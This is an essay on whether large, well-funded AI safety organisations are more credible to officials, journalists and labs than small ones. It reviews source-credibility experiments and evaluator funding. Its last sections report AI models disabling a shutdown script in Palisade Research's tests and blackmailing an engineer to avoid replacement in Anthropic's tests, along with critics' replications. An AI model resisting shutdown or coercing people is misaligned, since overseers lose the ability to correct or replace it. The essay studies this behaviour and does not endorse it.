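# Are large, well-resourced AI safety organisations more credible than small ones?

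## Size, standing and credibility: the claim and the terms

AI safety organisations study how advanced artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and what might prevent it. They include charities, companies, university groups and government institutes. Some test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or deceiving users. Others forecast how fast the technology will advance, or advise legislators. Most AI safety organisations cannot compel anyone to do anything, so their influence depends on whether others believe them. The three audiences that matter most are journalists, politicians and officials, and the frontier labs, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable models.

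People who work on AI risk disagree about whether findings are more credible when they come from a large, well-funded organisation. The answer affects where donors should put their money. If size brings credibility, a few big groups will achieve more than many small ones with the same total budget.

The claim combines three questions: whether people believe a finding about AI risk, whether governments adopt audits of the labs, and whether labs let outsiders test a model before they release it. The answers can differ. A newspaper may quote a three-person group because its demonstration is striking, while the lab whose model the group tested gives it no more access than any paying customer has.

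### Terms

Size here means only an organisation's staff and yearly budget. Standing is what an audience grants an organisation because of what it is (a ministry, a university, a known firm), apart from any particular finding. Large organisations often have high standing, but a ministry's AI unit could have it with only ten staff. Credibility is an audience's readiness to believe a finding, or act on it, because of who reports it. The source effect is the difference in how readers judge the same finding when it appears under two different names.

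An outside evaluator is an organisation that tests a lab's models or safety practices and is not part of the lab. Early access lets it use a model before the public can. An embedded evaluator works inside the lab, with access close to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for embedding because some of the worst risks may arise while a lab is using a model internally, long before release, and many depend on the lab's procedures as much as on the model. Testing only the finished model in the last weeks before release misses both.

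In an audit, an outside body checks whether a lab's safety claims are true or whether the lab follows its stated rules. An evaluator is independent if it has no ties, above all through money or access, that give it a reason to please the lab.

### How large the organisations are

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is the outside evaluator with the most publicly available figures. It is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that split off from another safety charity in 2023. *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a New York Times profile reprinted in The Star, put its staff at 30 in April 2026. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), a critical newsletter essay by SE Gyges, put it at about 35 by September. The later figure is consistent with METR's own list of 25 technical and seven operations staff, in addition to its leadership and policy staff.

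METR's finances are less clear. Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, a profile on a charity-data site, gives an operating budget of around $8.2 million for 2025, while GiveRadar's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research* gives annual revenue of $14 million without naming the year. Both figures may be right, since a growing charity's income and spending can differ that much. METR sought more money in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), telling donors that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026.

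Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against the people using them, is as old as METR. It marked its first anniversary in May 2024 (Apollo Research, 2024). Palisade Research, the AI Futures Project (the group behind the widely read *AI 2027* scenario) and Transluce are non-profits. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test models.

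Accenture, a global consulting firm, entered this field in September 2026, when Anthropic chose its specialist AI business, Faculty, to lead a programme of embedded evaluation. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year from each, about 24 times METR's 2025 budget.

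| Organisation | Founded | Staff | Yearly budget | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 2023 | about 35 (September 2026) | about $8.2 million (2025) | donations, including from the UK AI Security Institute; a small European AI Office contract (2026) |
| Apollo Research | 2023 | total unknown; 3 in its San Francisco office (May 2026) | unknown | fees for evaluations (November 2025); other sources unknown |
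| Palisade Research | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| AI Futures Project | 2024 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Transluce | 2024 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2023 | unknown | unknown | British government |
| US CAISI | 2023, under an earlier name | unknown | unknown | US government |
| Accenture | 1989, under an earlier name | several hundred thousand (2025) | revenue of tens of billions of dollars (2025) | business and government clients; Anthropic for its embedded evaluators (September 2026) |

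An entry of "unknown" does not mean that the organisation withholds the figure.

### How size could help or hurt

The best reason to believe a large group is that it may have better evidence. Testing AI models takes a lot of labour. To make its best-known chart, which tracks the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete, METR hired expert developers to do the same tasks so that it had human times for comparison. Its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 drew on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and several weeks that one researcher spent working inside Anthropic, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that hiring was the main limit on such work, and that fundraising limited hiring because the labs' pay has soared. Still, METR produced the Frontier Risk Report with a staff of about 30,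 so better evidence requires some money but apparently not a very large organisation.

Name recognition matters before anyone has looked at the evidence, when a reporter or a legislator's aide decides which of forty emails to open. A large group has more chances to become familiar, but METR's chart is a reason not to assume that fame comes from size. The New York Times profile called METR obscure in the same sentence that said no other AI data had caught public attention like its chart.

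Large organisations also have the more mundane advantage of staff for press and government work. In a group of three, whoever answers a legislative committee's clerk stops doing research for the week. METR hired policy staff and an experienced chief operating officer in spring 2026, and in September its president, Chris Painter, gave METR's written testimony to the US Senate on incidents involving AI agents.

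For early access, how well an organisation handles secrets may matter more than any of this. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators therefore hold material worth stealing. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. Much of that cost is fixed, so it is hardest for the smallest groups to afford.

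An organisation with many clients or donors also has more to lose if it turns out to have been wrong or dishonest, and an audience that knows this has a reason to trust it. Economists first made this argument about accounting firms. The argument holds only if somebody is likely to discover the error.

Size can also reduce credibility. Large organisations tend to have more commercial ties, and an evaluator may be paid by the company it evaluates. Anthropic will pay Accenture for its work, though *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the lab itself considers pooled or government funding better. Part of Accenture's wider business is also helping clients deploy AI.

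Small evaluators also have such ties, and each handles them differently. Apollo Research charges for evaluations. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) requires a fair market price, rules out payment that depends on the result, and bars staff with a financial interest in the organisation under test from taking part. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses large amounts of free computing credit from them, which SE Gyges regards as payment in another form. Barnes once wrote that METR was open to donations from individual lab employees, within limits, but its current rule excludes donations from employees of frontier AI companies. None of these differences follows from headcount, so independence needs to be treated separately from size.

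The drawbacks that people inside growing organisations mention most are caution and slowness. A former researcher at Rethink Priorities, a research group in the effective altruism movement (which has financed much AI safety work), described feeling less free to share rough or controversial ideas as the group grew, because it had more reputation to lose. Some reports took longer than they deserved, and preliminary results on unpromising topics never came out. What such an organisation does publish has gone through more checking, but when it publishes nothing on a topic, readers have more trouble telling why.

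A large organisation also runs all its projects under one name, so a scandal in one damages the reputation of the rest. When small groups work under separate names, a scandal at one can leave the others' reputations intact.

### More organisations or larger ones

Safety researchers have argued about the size of their organisations for years, though mostly for reasons other than credibility. In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn, who had just started Apollo Research, argued for more organisations and acknowledged his bias as a founder. His main argument was that existing groups were turning away people who could have contributed, and were not growing fast enough to take them in. He estimated that there were between two and 20 times as many capable candidates as places, but admitted that he had no solid method behind the estimate.

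Hobbhahn estimated that the field had 100 to 500 full-time researchers, compared with 130,000 people on the Manhattan Project and 400,000 on the Apollo programme. If making AI safe is about as hard as those projects were, the field has to grow roughly a thousandfold. He thought a handful of existing organisations could perhaps manage tenfold growth every four years, but that tenfold growth every two years, which his forecasts called for, probably required new ones. Little would be lost if a new organisation failed, because its staff could move to another.

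Some replies started from the opposite intuition, that it makes more sense to enlarge an existing organisation, which already has managers, administrative staff and researchers who can work together. One commenter used to hold this view but dropped it after talking to people at such organisations, who said that large groups are hard to manage and slow to change direction, and that their teams share one reputation. A grant officer at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the field, said that money for new organisations, particularly those with young founders, often led to complications that academic grants did not, and that she had no team to assess the proposals. She therefore set a higher bar for funding someone to found an organisation than for funding the same person to do something else.

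Hobbhahn said little about reputation, and what he did say was about recruitment. He noted that Apollo had no long track record, expected better-known groups to attract even stronger applicants, and listed status among the advantages of the big labs. He did not discuss whether an official or a newspaper would believe an unknown group. The replies didn't cover it either, apart from the worry about shared reputation.

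A parallel debate over centralisation in effective altruism came closer to the question. It followed the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder's charitable fund had favoured new and little-known grantees. The opening proposal was that 20 organisations of 50 people would be better than three such organisations surrounded by people working alone, and that a single organisation of 1,000 would probably be worst of all. Most of the argument concerned health insurance, management and legal risk, but one participant argued that scattered small groups do not build up a name with policymakers, whereas a charity like Save the Children easily gets meetings with ministers because it looks after its global brand. The evidence was personal experience, and getting a meeting does not show that the minister believes what the charity says. Save the Children is also old, famous and uncontroversial,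 any of which might explain its access.

Opponents wanted competition, and one of them tried to show with arithmetic that donors lose control over large organisations. Suppose two organisations run two projects each, and a donor gives to one of them. There are 24 ways to rank the four projects. If the gift shows only that the donor prefers some project at the chosen organisation to some project at the other, it is consistent with 20 of those rankings. With one project each, it is consistent with one ranking out of two. The assumption about what the gift shows is unfavourable to large organisations, since a gift from a donor who always backs the organisation with the single best project would narrow the rankings to 12. The example also bears on credibility, though the debate did not draw this out. People sometimes treat a large budget as a sign that informed donors have checked the work, but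 the more projects an organisation runs, the less its budget shows about any one of them.

Hobbhahn's organisation has since moved towards growth. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it would become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit, because it said the problem required "significantly larger scale". It justified this scale by the amount of work to be done and the demand for that work. Growth is compatible with Hobbhahn's 2023 position, since someone can want both many organisations and bigger ones.

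### Why a simple comparison misleads

Comparing how often journalists quote large and small groups, or how often labs give them access, would not show whether size itself makes a group more credible, because good work attracts money. A group may be large because its earlier findings held up, and audiences may believe it for the same reason, in which case its size adds nothing to its credibility.

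Comparing how often large and small groups are believed can mislead badly, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of all groups do good work, and reporters judge only the work, believing 70 per cent of reports from good groups and 30 per cent from poor ones. Donors can tell the difference fairly well, so 80 per cent of the good groups become large, but only 20 per cent of the poor ones do. If every group issues the same number of reports, reporters will believe 62 per cent of those from large groups and 38 per cent of those from small ones, a gap of 24 percentage points, even though no reporter takes size into account.

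Credibility can also help an organisation grow. METR received funding both before and after it became famous, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. According to Impala, it received a grant of more than $4.5 million in 2024. In March 2025 it published the chart that made it famous, and by June 2026 it was thanking donors for a new round of hiring. Access to AI companies' models is part of the same cycle. METR could write its Frontier Risk Report only because four companies had given it access to their internal models, and it then presented the report to donors as a result of their support.

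If researchers randomly assign officials to see the same finding under one of two organisations' names, the quality of the work cannot explain any difference in how the officials respond. Such an experiment measures the source effect, which is the effect of the name on their response. It isolates the effect of size only if the two organisations differ in size and are otherwise alike. This is hard to arrange because the large organisations that people recognise are usually ministries, universities or well-known firms, which have standing for reasons other than size.

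Outside experiments, the useful comparisons are between small organisations with long records and large ones with short records. METR is small and has a long record of testing frontier models, while Accenture is enormous and new to embedded evaluation, so a lab's choice between them would be some evidence of what labs value. That evidence would be inconclusive, because Accenture also knows how businesses use AI, which Anthropic cited as part of Accenture's contribution.

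An even cleaner case would be one where an organisation's budget and its audience's response changed suddenly, while its methods and people stayed the same. Apollo's expansion might have been such a case, but Apollo changed its legal form and began selling a monitoring product at about the same time.

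## Officials: experiments that change the name on the same evidence

Several teams of political scientists and economists have shown officials the same evidence under randomly assigned organisation names. Most of these experiments concerned minimum wages, tourism or road safety, so applying them to AI safety takes some extrapolation, but they are the most direct evidence on how the source affects officials' judgements.

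### Universities, think tanks and advocacy groups

In *Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (2017), Doberstein tested policy analysts in the government of British Columbia, who brief senior officials and ministers on outside research. The analysts read excerpts of research by academics, think tanks and advocacy groups, and rated each on a four-step scale from "very credible" to "not credible at all". The excerpts covered the minimum wage and income splitting, a tax rule that lets couples shift income from the higher earner to the lower. Half of the analysts saw the true authorship. For the other half, Doberstein switched the names at random but left the text unchanged.

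Doberstein gave two examples of the effect in *Do Think Tanks Matter?*, a Public Health Post article for general readers. One was a report on raising British Columbia's minimum wage, written by the Fraser Institute, a prolific right-leaning think tank. Under the institute's name, it got the lowest average rating of all the minimum-wage excerpts. When analysts believed that University of Toronto academics had written it, the odds of their choosing a higher credibility category rose by nearly 300 per cent. The other example was a study by University of Toronto economists. It rated very highly under their names, but those odds fell by 68 per cent when it carried the name of the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank.

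A rise of nearly 300 per cent in the odds that an analyst finds the report credible means a smaller rise in the share of analysts who do. Suppose 30 per cent would have called it at least somewhat credible under the Fraser Institute's name, which is odds of 3 to 7. Quadrupling the odds gives 12 to 7, or 63 per cent. Similarly, a 68 per cent fall in the odds would take a study from 80 per cent to about 56 per cent. These starting figures are invented, but with one like the first, a change of name roughly doubles the share of analysts who find the report credible, which is still a very large effect.

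Across all the excerpts, analysts gave the most credibility to academics, less to think tanks and least to advocacy groups. Doberstein repeated the experiment in Ontario, Saskatchewan and Newfoundland and found much the same, according to UBC Okanagan News' *Do think-tanks matter?* (2016). *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (Doberstein, 2016) gives the total as 701 analysts in four provinces. The published replication, *The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (2017), confirmed the original results with a larger sample and further randomisation.

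The type of institution fits the ranking better than size does, though this is only suggestive because Doberstein did not choose the organisations for their staff or budgets. The University of Toronto is far bigger than any Canadian think tank, which is consistent with a ranking by size. But the advocacy groups at the bottom included the Canadian Labour Congress, the country's main federation of trade unions, and the Canadian Federation of Independent Business, a national lobby for small firms, neither of which is tiny. The Fraser Institute's name was also a handicap, even though the institute is prominent.

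In the replication, as in the original, analysts found sources they saw as more ideological much less credible. Doberstein thought the analysts had some reason for this, since many think tanks and advocacy groups reach conclusions that always seem to match their known positions. He exempted the few think tanks with no obvious leaning. But he worried the analysts were giving academics "a free pass", because academics also have biases and sometimes leave inconvenient results unpublished.

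It's unclear how this applies to a group like METR, which is neither a university nor a think tank with a known party line. Officials might treat it as a research body or as another advocacy group with a worrying report about AI. The minimum wage is also an unusually hard subject for a think tank to be believed on, because anyone in politics can guess the Fraser Institute's conclusion before reading its report. The penalty might be smaller for a measurement of how often an AI model breaks into a test network.

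### Political alignment

The Canadian analysts only gave ratings, but García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption*, measured what officials did. They needed advice that no politician had an ideological reason to reject, so they used the finding of an earlier randomised trial that small improvements to a Spanish town's Wikipedia page raised overnight stays by 9 per cent. Adding photographs or a paragraph about the local festival costs almost nothing, and Wikipedia's edit history shows whether anyone has done it.

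The sample was 5,678 of Spain's 8,131 municipalities, all with some interest in tourism. The researchers divided them at random into six groups of about 950. One group received nothing. Between May and December 2022, mayors and tourism councillors in the other five received emails with the same short summary of the evidence and a link to a longer text. For three groups, the longer text was a policy brief with the same wording but a different named source. The source was a think tank on the municipal government's side of politics, a think tank on the opposite side, or a professor at the London School of Economics (LSE), who co-wrote the study and used the university's letterhead. The LSE served as a prestigious research institution that Spanish councillors would not associate with left or right. The last two groups received a newspaper article, one group from an aligned source and the other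 from an opposed source.

The think tanks were FAES on the right and Fundación Alternativas on the left, arguably the most influential on each side in Spain. All the emails came from the account of a small tourism research centre, and recipients learned whose evidence it was only after opening them. Two coders who did not know which group a municipality was in then checked its Wikipedia page for the recommended changes.

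| Whose name the evidence carried | Municipalities that made a recommended change | Approximate number out of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 2.55% | 24 |
| Opposed think tank | 2.74% | 26 |
| Opposed newspaper | 2.96% | 28 |
| LSE professor | 3.49% | 33 |
| Aligned newspaper | 4.22% | 40 |
| Aligned think tank | 4.23% | 40 |

Adoption was more than 65 per cent higher with an aligned sender than with no message, but hardly higher with an opposed sender. The published paper, *Ideological alignment and evidence-based policy adoption* (Garcia-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues, 2026, *American Economic Review*), reports the same 65 per cent. In absolute terms, though, the best senders persuaded fewer than two extra municipalities in every hundred. The 84 researchers whom the team asked to predict the results ranked the senders correctly, but they expected about a third of municipalities to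 act on an aligned sender's advice, when only about 4 per cent did.

FAES was the aligned sender in right-wing towns and the opposed sender in left-wing towns, and Fundación Alternativas was the reverse. Each think tank's staff, budget and fame were the same in both cases, so the difference in response came from the match between sender and reader rather than from their size. A well-known, well-funded organisation can still have almost no credibility with half of its audience.

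The LSE result is much harder to interpret. Its letterhead raised adoption by an estimated 0.94 percentage points, a little over half the effect of an aligned think tank. If the letterhead had no effect, chance would still produce a difference that large about 27 per cent of the time. The researchers also could not distinguish the LSE's effect from that of an aligned think tank (p = 0.34). The margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.7 points to a rise of about 2.6, so the prestigious name may have done nothing or may have doubled adoption. Detecting an effect of 0.94 points reliably would have required groups six or seven times as large, and Spain does not have enough municipalities for that.

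The LSE letterhead also seemed to work well in left-wing municipalities and hardly at all in right-wing ones. This finding comes from splitting an already noisy result, so it deserves little weight. If it is right, a university that its own staff consider neutral may not look neutral to everyone.

The effect of prestige can also depend on the country. Guedes-Neto, in *Bureaucratic Interest in Academic Evidence*, reports an experiment that invited nearly 9,000 national officials in Peru, India and Tanzania to learn about a website summarising hundreds of randomised trials. Each invitation came, at random, from either American researchers working in the country or similar local researchers. Officials in Peru responded more to the Americans, but those in India and Tanzania did not. Some invitations also used a common way of advertising credibility, mentioning that others in the official's ministry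 had shown interest. Officials who read this were less likely to respond. The suggested explanation is that they either expected colleagues to share what they learned or saw no advantage in knowing what colleagues already knew.

Political alignment mattered even for something as harmless as a Wikipedia page. García-Hombrados and colleagues could rule out the explanation that officials avoid reading material from the other side, because recipients were about equally likely to click on the links whichever name they had seen. Party discipline also seems an unlikely cause, because a think tank linked to the mayor's own party had no more effect than one that merely shared its side of politics. Mayors may instead assume that a friendly think tank wants the town to do well and has picked useful advice, or they may find it uncomfortable to accept that the other side is right.

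This mechanism would matter less for AI safety if the subject were nonpartisan. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, notes that early AI policymaking in the United States did appear bipartisan, although the paper is about how such issues turn partisan. Use of scientific evidence in American politics already divides by party in general. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Furnas and colleagues that congressional committees and think tanks aligned with different parties draw on largely separate research, with only 5 per cent of the papers they cited being cited by both sides. The Spanish results also show that a neutral topic gives limited protection, since nearly everyone agreed that the Wikipedia advice was neutral. For the mechanism to operate, officials only have to associate the messenger with a political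 side, which they might do because of its donors.

### Belief and action

In spring 2023 García-Hombrados and colleagues ran a follow-up survey to test whether the name changed what officials believed. They invited 17,044 local policymakers, and 1,600 completed it. The survey included a second experiment, with 951 people in the analysis, about road signs that display the number of traffic deaths. Most respondents expected the signs to reduce accidents or make no difference. Respondents then read a summary of a study in *Science* which found that the signs increase accidents. As before, the summary carried the name of an aligned think tank, an opposed one or the LSE.

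The study was believed by 50 per cent of policymakers when it carried the opposed think tank's name, 68 per cent when it carried an aligned think tank's name, and 70 per cent when it carried the LSE's. The shares who both believed it and said they would follow its recommendation were 20, 28 and 34 per cent respectively. The study had passed review at *Science*, and all of the policymakers had read that it appeared in a leading scientific journal.

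On belief, the prestigious institution did at least as well as an ally, though the small difference could be chance. García-Hombrados and colleagues compared this with the Wikipedia experiment, where the ally seemed to do nearly twice as well, and suggested that something beyond belief drives action, but did not identify it. The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The gap in the Wikipedia experiment was not statistically significant, and starting a new policy may differ from abandoning an existing one. The municipalities from the main experiment that answered the survey were also much larger than those that did not, with about 22,000 inhabitants on average compared with about 5,000.

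If the idea is right, an AI safety group's research reputation and its political closeness to a legislator could have different effects. A respected neutral institution might persuade a legislator that AI agents can evade human monitoring, but the legislator might vote for an audit law only after hearing the same thing from a political ally.

### The only one of these experiments about AI

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with a leading AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. They sent the emails in late 2021, before ChatGPT was released, when most legislators had thought much less about AI than they have now. Each email invited the office to a webinar for state legislators.

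The emails came in six versions. One third of the emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Another third gave expert information with fact sheets. The rest were the control, which, as Schiff and Schiff explain, gave basic background on the organisation and a link to its website. Within each type, half of the emails stressed economic and geopolitical competition and half stressed social and ethical effects. The researchers counted clicks on the links and the registration button, and attendance at the webinar.

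Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories by 34 per cent, compared with the message about the organisation. The difference was too small to conclude that stories work better. The competitive and ethical versions did equally well. Offices in better-resourced legislatures engaged more, as did those in states with less experience of AI legislation.

Every office in this experiment heard from the same non-partisan think tank, so the experiment tests what a message should contain and cannot show whether offices would have clicked as often had a three-person group sent the fact sheets. The message about the organisation did worst, but that does not show that substance matters more than reputation. This control message was also probably duller, since a link to an organisation's home page gives a busy aide less reason to click than a story about a man the police arrested by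 mistake. And a click is a sign of interest, which can come before anyone has decided whether to believe the source.

The results are still encouraging for small groups. For the same sender name, an email's content changes how many offices respond, and a good story takes few resources to write. A group that has a striking demonstration of what an AI model can do could build a story around it.

### Larger studies and longer submissions

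Large organisations may still have an indirect advantage, because they can afford better evidence, and officials seem to notice some of the difference. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues offered 764 Brazilian municipal officials, mostly mayors, the results of studies on early childhood programmes in exchange for lottery tickets for a trip to the United States. The officials were willing to give up more tickets for studies with larger samples, and those studies changed their beliefs more. Whether a study came from a rich or a poor country made no difference. Of the officials who preferred larger studies, 59 per cent mentioned statistical precision when asked why.

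However, a small organisation can run a study with a large sample if somebody pays for it. The researchers roughly calculated that the mayors also gave sample size less weight than they should have under a standard statistical model. In a second experiment in the same project, they invited mayors to a 45-minute session on reminder letters for taxpayers. Attending made a municipality 10 percentage points more likely to use the letters, a much bigger effect than in Spain. The organisers were researchers from well-known universities and a municipal association that the mayors trusted. Hjort and colleagues did not vary the organisers, and they listed the credibility of different sources as a question for later research.

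Outside experiments, the closest evidence on resources comes from American rulemaking. Federal agencies must invite and consider written comments on most proposed rules. A review by Tran and colleagues reports that early studies found little sign of disproportionate business influence, while later ones with more data found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, influence final rules more than others do. But Love's study of 854 rules found that about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups, to have a record that would stand up in court. A large organisation may therefore be cited in an official document without having convinced anyone.

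Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal consultations about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. So the commenters with the most money generally did not give regulators the most evidence. The data cover the comments regulators received, but not whether regulators believed them.

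### How to test size itself

Officials respond to the type of institution and to its perceived politics, but none of these experiments varied its size. Researchers could test size fairly easily in a survey. They could write a short report on an AI model, finding for example that the model could break into a simulated company network, and attribute it to an invented non-profit. Every official would read that the non-profit was five years old, had no party ties and took no money from frontier labs. Half would read that it had eight staff and a budget of $1 million, and the other half that it had 150 staff and a budget of $30 million. All the officials would then say whether they believed the finding and whether they would pass it on to a minister or committee.

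If the larger organisation did better, officials might be assuming that it had run more tests. To check this, the researchers could tell a random half of each group of officials how many times the testers had repeated the attack and that a second team had got the same result. If the advantage disappeared among officials who had this information, they had been using size as a clue to the quality of the evidence, and a small organisation could get the same benefit by describing its methods well. If the advantage remained, a donor who wanted officials to believe a finding would have a reason to prefer bigger organisations even when their work was no better.

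If about half of the officials believed the report, such a survey would need nearly 800 of them to reliably detect a gap of 10 percentage points, and about 3,100 to detect a gap of five points. Measuring whether offices act on a report would be harder. If 3 per cent acted on a small group's report and 4 per cent on a large group's, the experiment would need more than 10,000 offices to reliably detect the difference. All the US state legislatures together have about 7,300.

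Another drawback of invented organisations is that officials can't look them up, as they normally could. A field experiment could avoid deception by having real organisations email officials their own findings, randomly including or leaving out a sentence that states their staff and budget. Comparing responses to the two versions of the same organisation's email would hold its record, politics and type constant. If officials care about size, the sentence should help large organisations and hurt small ones. The test would miss any effect on officials who already knew how big the organisation was, so it would work best with organisations that few officials had heard of.

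## Journalists: an experiment with 181 reporters, and coverage of small groups and labs

Science journalists seem to care little about a university's prestige when they judge a finding, at least when they have a summary of it. For *How Do Science Journalists Evaluate Psychology Research?* (2023), Bottesini, Aschwanden and colleagues gave 181 journalists, most of them American, one-paragraph descriptions of made-up psychology studies. Each journalist read eight and rated how trustworthy and newsworthy each study was. The researchers randomly varied four details. The sample had either 50 to 89 people or 500 to 1,000, and consisted of either local volunteers or people from across the country. The p value, which measures how easily chance alone could produce such a result, was either just under the usual cut-off of 0.05 or far below it. The university was either prestigious, such as Yale, or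 less so, such as East Carolina.

Larger samples raised journalists' trust by 0.73 points on a seven-point scale, and their ratings of newsworthiness by 0.59. Prestige had no effect on either. Its estimated effect on trust was a decrease of a hundredth of a point, with a margin of error of about an eighth of a point. The results for sample type and p value were inconclusive, but any effects were probably small.

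Yale has a far bigger budget than East Carolina, so this is also weak evidence that journalists do not reward size. But every study in the experiment came from a university, and a reporter who treats Yale and East Carolina alike might still trust both more than an unknown non-profit. The Canadian policy analysts in Doberstein's experiments reacted to an institution's type and politics, and Bottesini and colleagues varied neither. The sample size result does suggest that rich organisations have the same indirect advantage as in the experiment with Brazilian mayors, since large samples cost money.

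The journalists were also an unusual group. They came through the professional network of Christie Aschwanden, a science journalist who has written a lot about psychology findings that other researchers could not reproduce. According to The Journalist's Resource's *How do science journalists decide whether a psychology study is worth covering?*, the researchers limited their conclusions to American journalists with some knowledge of that problem. About a fifth also guessed that university prestige was one of the variables. On average, the group disagreed that prestige makes a study more valid, and people who reject that idea and suspect they are being tested on it may take extra care not to let a famous name sway them.

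### Why reporters say that reputation matters

In interviews, journalists say they rely heavily on reputation. Alice Fleerackers, a journalism researcher, and her colleagues talked to 23 health, science and environment reporters in Europe and North America about predatory journals, which charge scientists to publish and do little or no checking of their work. The University of Amsterdam's *The hidden cost of reputation-driven science reporting* (2025) reports that reputation was by far the reporters' most common test of a journal, and that some only covered research from top journals like *Science* and *Nature*. One reporter quoted in The Journalist's Resource's *Study sheds light on journalists’ knowledge of predatory journals* usually didn't trust a paper in an unfamiliar journal, reasoning that a trustworthy paper would have appeared somewhere better.

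That study was about how reporters judge journals, while the experiment never named a journal, so the two findings partly concern different kinds of prestige. One journalist in the experiment wrote that the journal's name mattered more to them than the university's. But this can't fully explain the difference, because journalists in a separate set of 19 interviews said they also chose studies by the reputation of the authors and their institutions (Fleerackers and colleagues, 2025, *From impact metrics and open science to communicating research*).

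The experiment gave journalists each study and asked for an opinion, so it didn't test how they choose studies. Some participants remarked that in real life their ratings would only have guided which studies to look into further. That choice probably matters, because a working reporter has to pick a few studies out of hundreds, often from press releases, and a familiar name may decide which ones they open. Once the reporter has read the methods and called an outside expert, the name may stop mattering. If so, the experiment began after prestige had had most of its effect. A better test would send reporters the same press release under different names and count the replies.

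An organisation's staff could also help through press releases. One journalist who wrote for the New York Times told Fleerackers and colleagues that the job would be impossible without press officers, especially for papers that are hard to read. Other interviewees distrusted promotion, but their paper cites a finding that up to 65 per cent of the sentences in news stories about research closely resembled the press release.

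Most AI safety findings appear outside journals, as preprints (papers posted before peer review), company reports or threads on X. In *Science in motion*, an interview study on preprints, almost all the journalists said that preprints needed more checking than reviewed papers. A reporter who normally relies on the journal needs another reason to trust an AI safety group, and the group's own name is the easiest one to use. This should favour the frontier labs over small non-profits.

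### Models that resisted shutdown or resorted to blackmail

Two findings from mid-2025 allow a rough comparison. Palisade Research, a small non-profit, gave AI models simple maths problems, warned them that a script might shut them down before they had finished, and asked them to allow it. Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down* reported that Palisade ran the test 100 times on each model, and that three OpenAI models disabled the script at least once, including o3 in seven runs. Palisade announced the result in a thread on X before it had written a paper, and Live Science quoted the thread. Tom's Hardware's *Latest OpenAI models ‘sabotaged a shutdown mechanism’ despite commands to the contrary* also covered the result.

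In the same month, Anthropic published a safety report on its new model, Claude Opus 4. The lab had placed the model in an invented company and let it read emails showing that the engineer about to replace it was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that the model often threatened to reveal the affair. On 20 June Anthropic published a larger study of its own and competitors' models. Fortune covered the study in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025), and the local television station FOX 29 covered it in *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds*.

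Palisade's work spread about as widely among general readers. The Guardian and Futurism covered the further tests it published that autumn, as did The Week's *AI models may be developing a 'survival drive'*. Only a full count of stories could show which finding got more coverage, but Palisade reached national newspapers without a lab's staff or budget.

Live Science covered both Palisade and Anthropic, so its wording gives a small hint about how much it trusted each. Its first headline on Palisade stated as fact that OpenAI's model had refused to shut down. Its headline on the later tests, *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, added that the models might be developing a survival drive, "study claims". *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie, cheat*, on Anthropic's research, used "study warns" in the headline and "has found" in the text. "Claims" expresses more doubt, but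 a survival drive is also a much bolder idea than anything in the other two headlines, so the difference may have nothing to do with the source. The site also called Palisade a company, which suggests that the reporter was not thinking about the type of organisation.

The outside commentators quoted in these stories did little to test either finding. The Guardian quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who had criticised the lab's safety practices, and Andrea Miotti, who runs a group that campaigns for limits on AI, both of whom were already worried about the technology. FOX 29 included the reaction "Yikes" from Elon Musk, whose company's model Anthropic had also tested.

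#### What critics said

The main objection to Palisade's test was that its instructions were ambiguous. The researchers had told the models to finish a list of problems and also to allow a shutdown that would stop them finishing. A model that disabled the shutdown script might simply have prioritised the first instruction over the second.

Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, checked this by running their own version of the experiment. Thorstad (2026) recounts in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions explained that complying meant continuing to ask for the next problem. It also disappeared when the models were told that the shutdown would wipe them and make room for a more capable system, which should have made a model that wanted to survive resist more.

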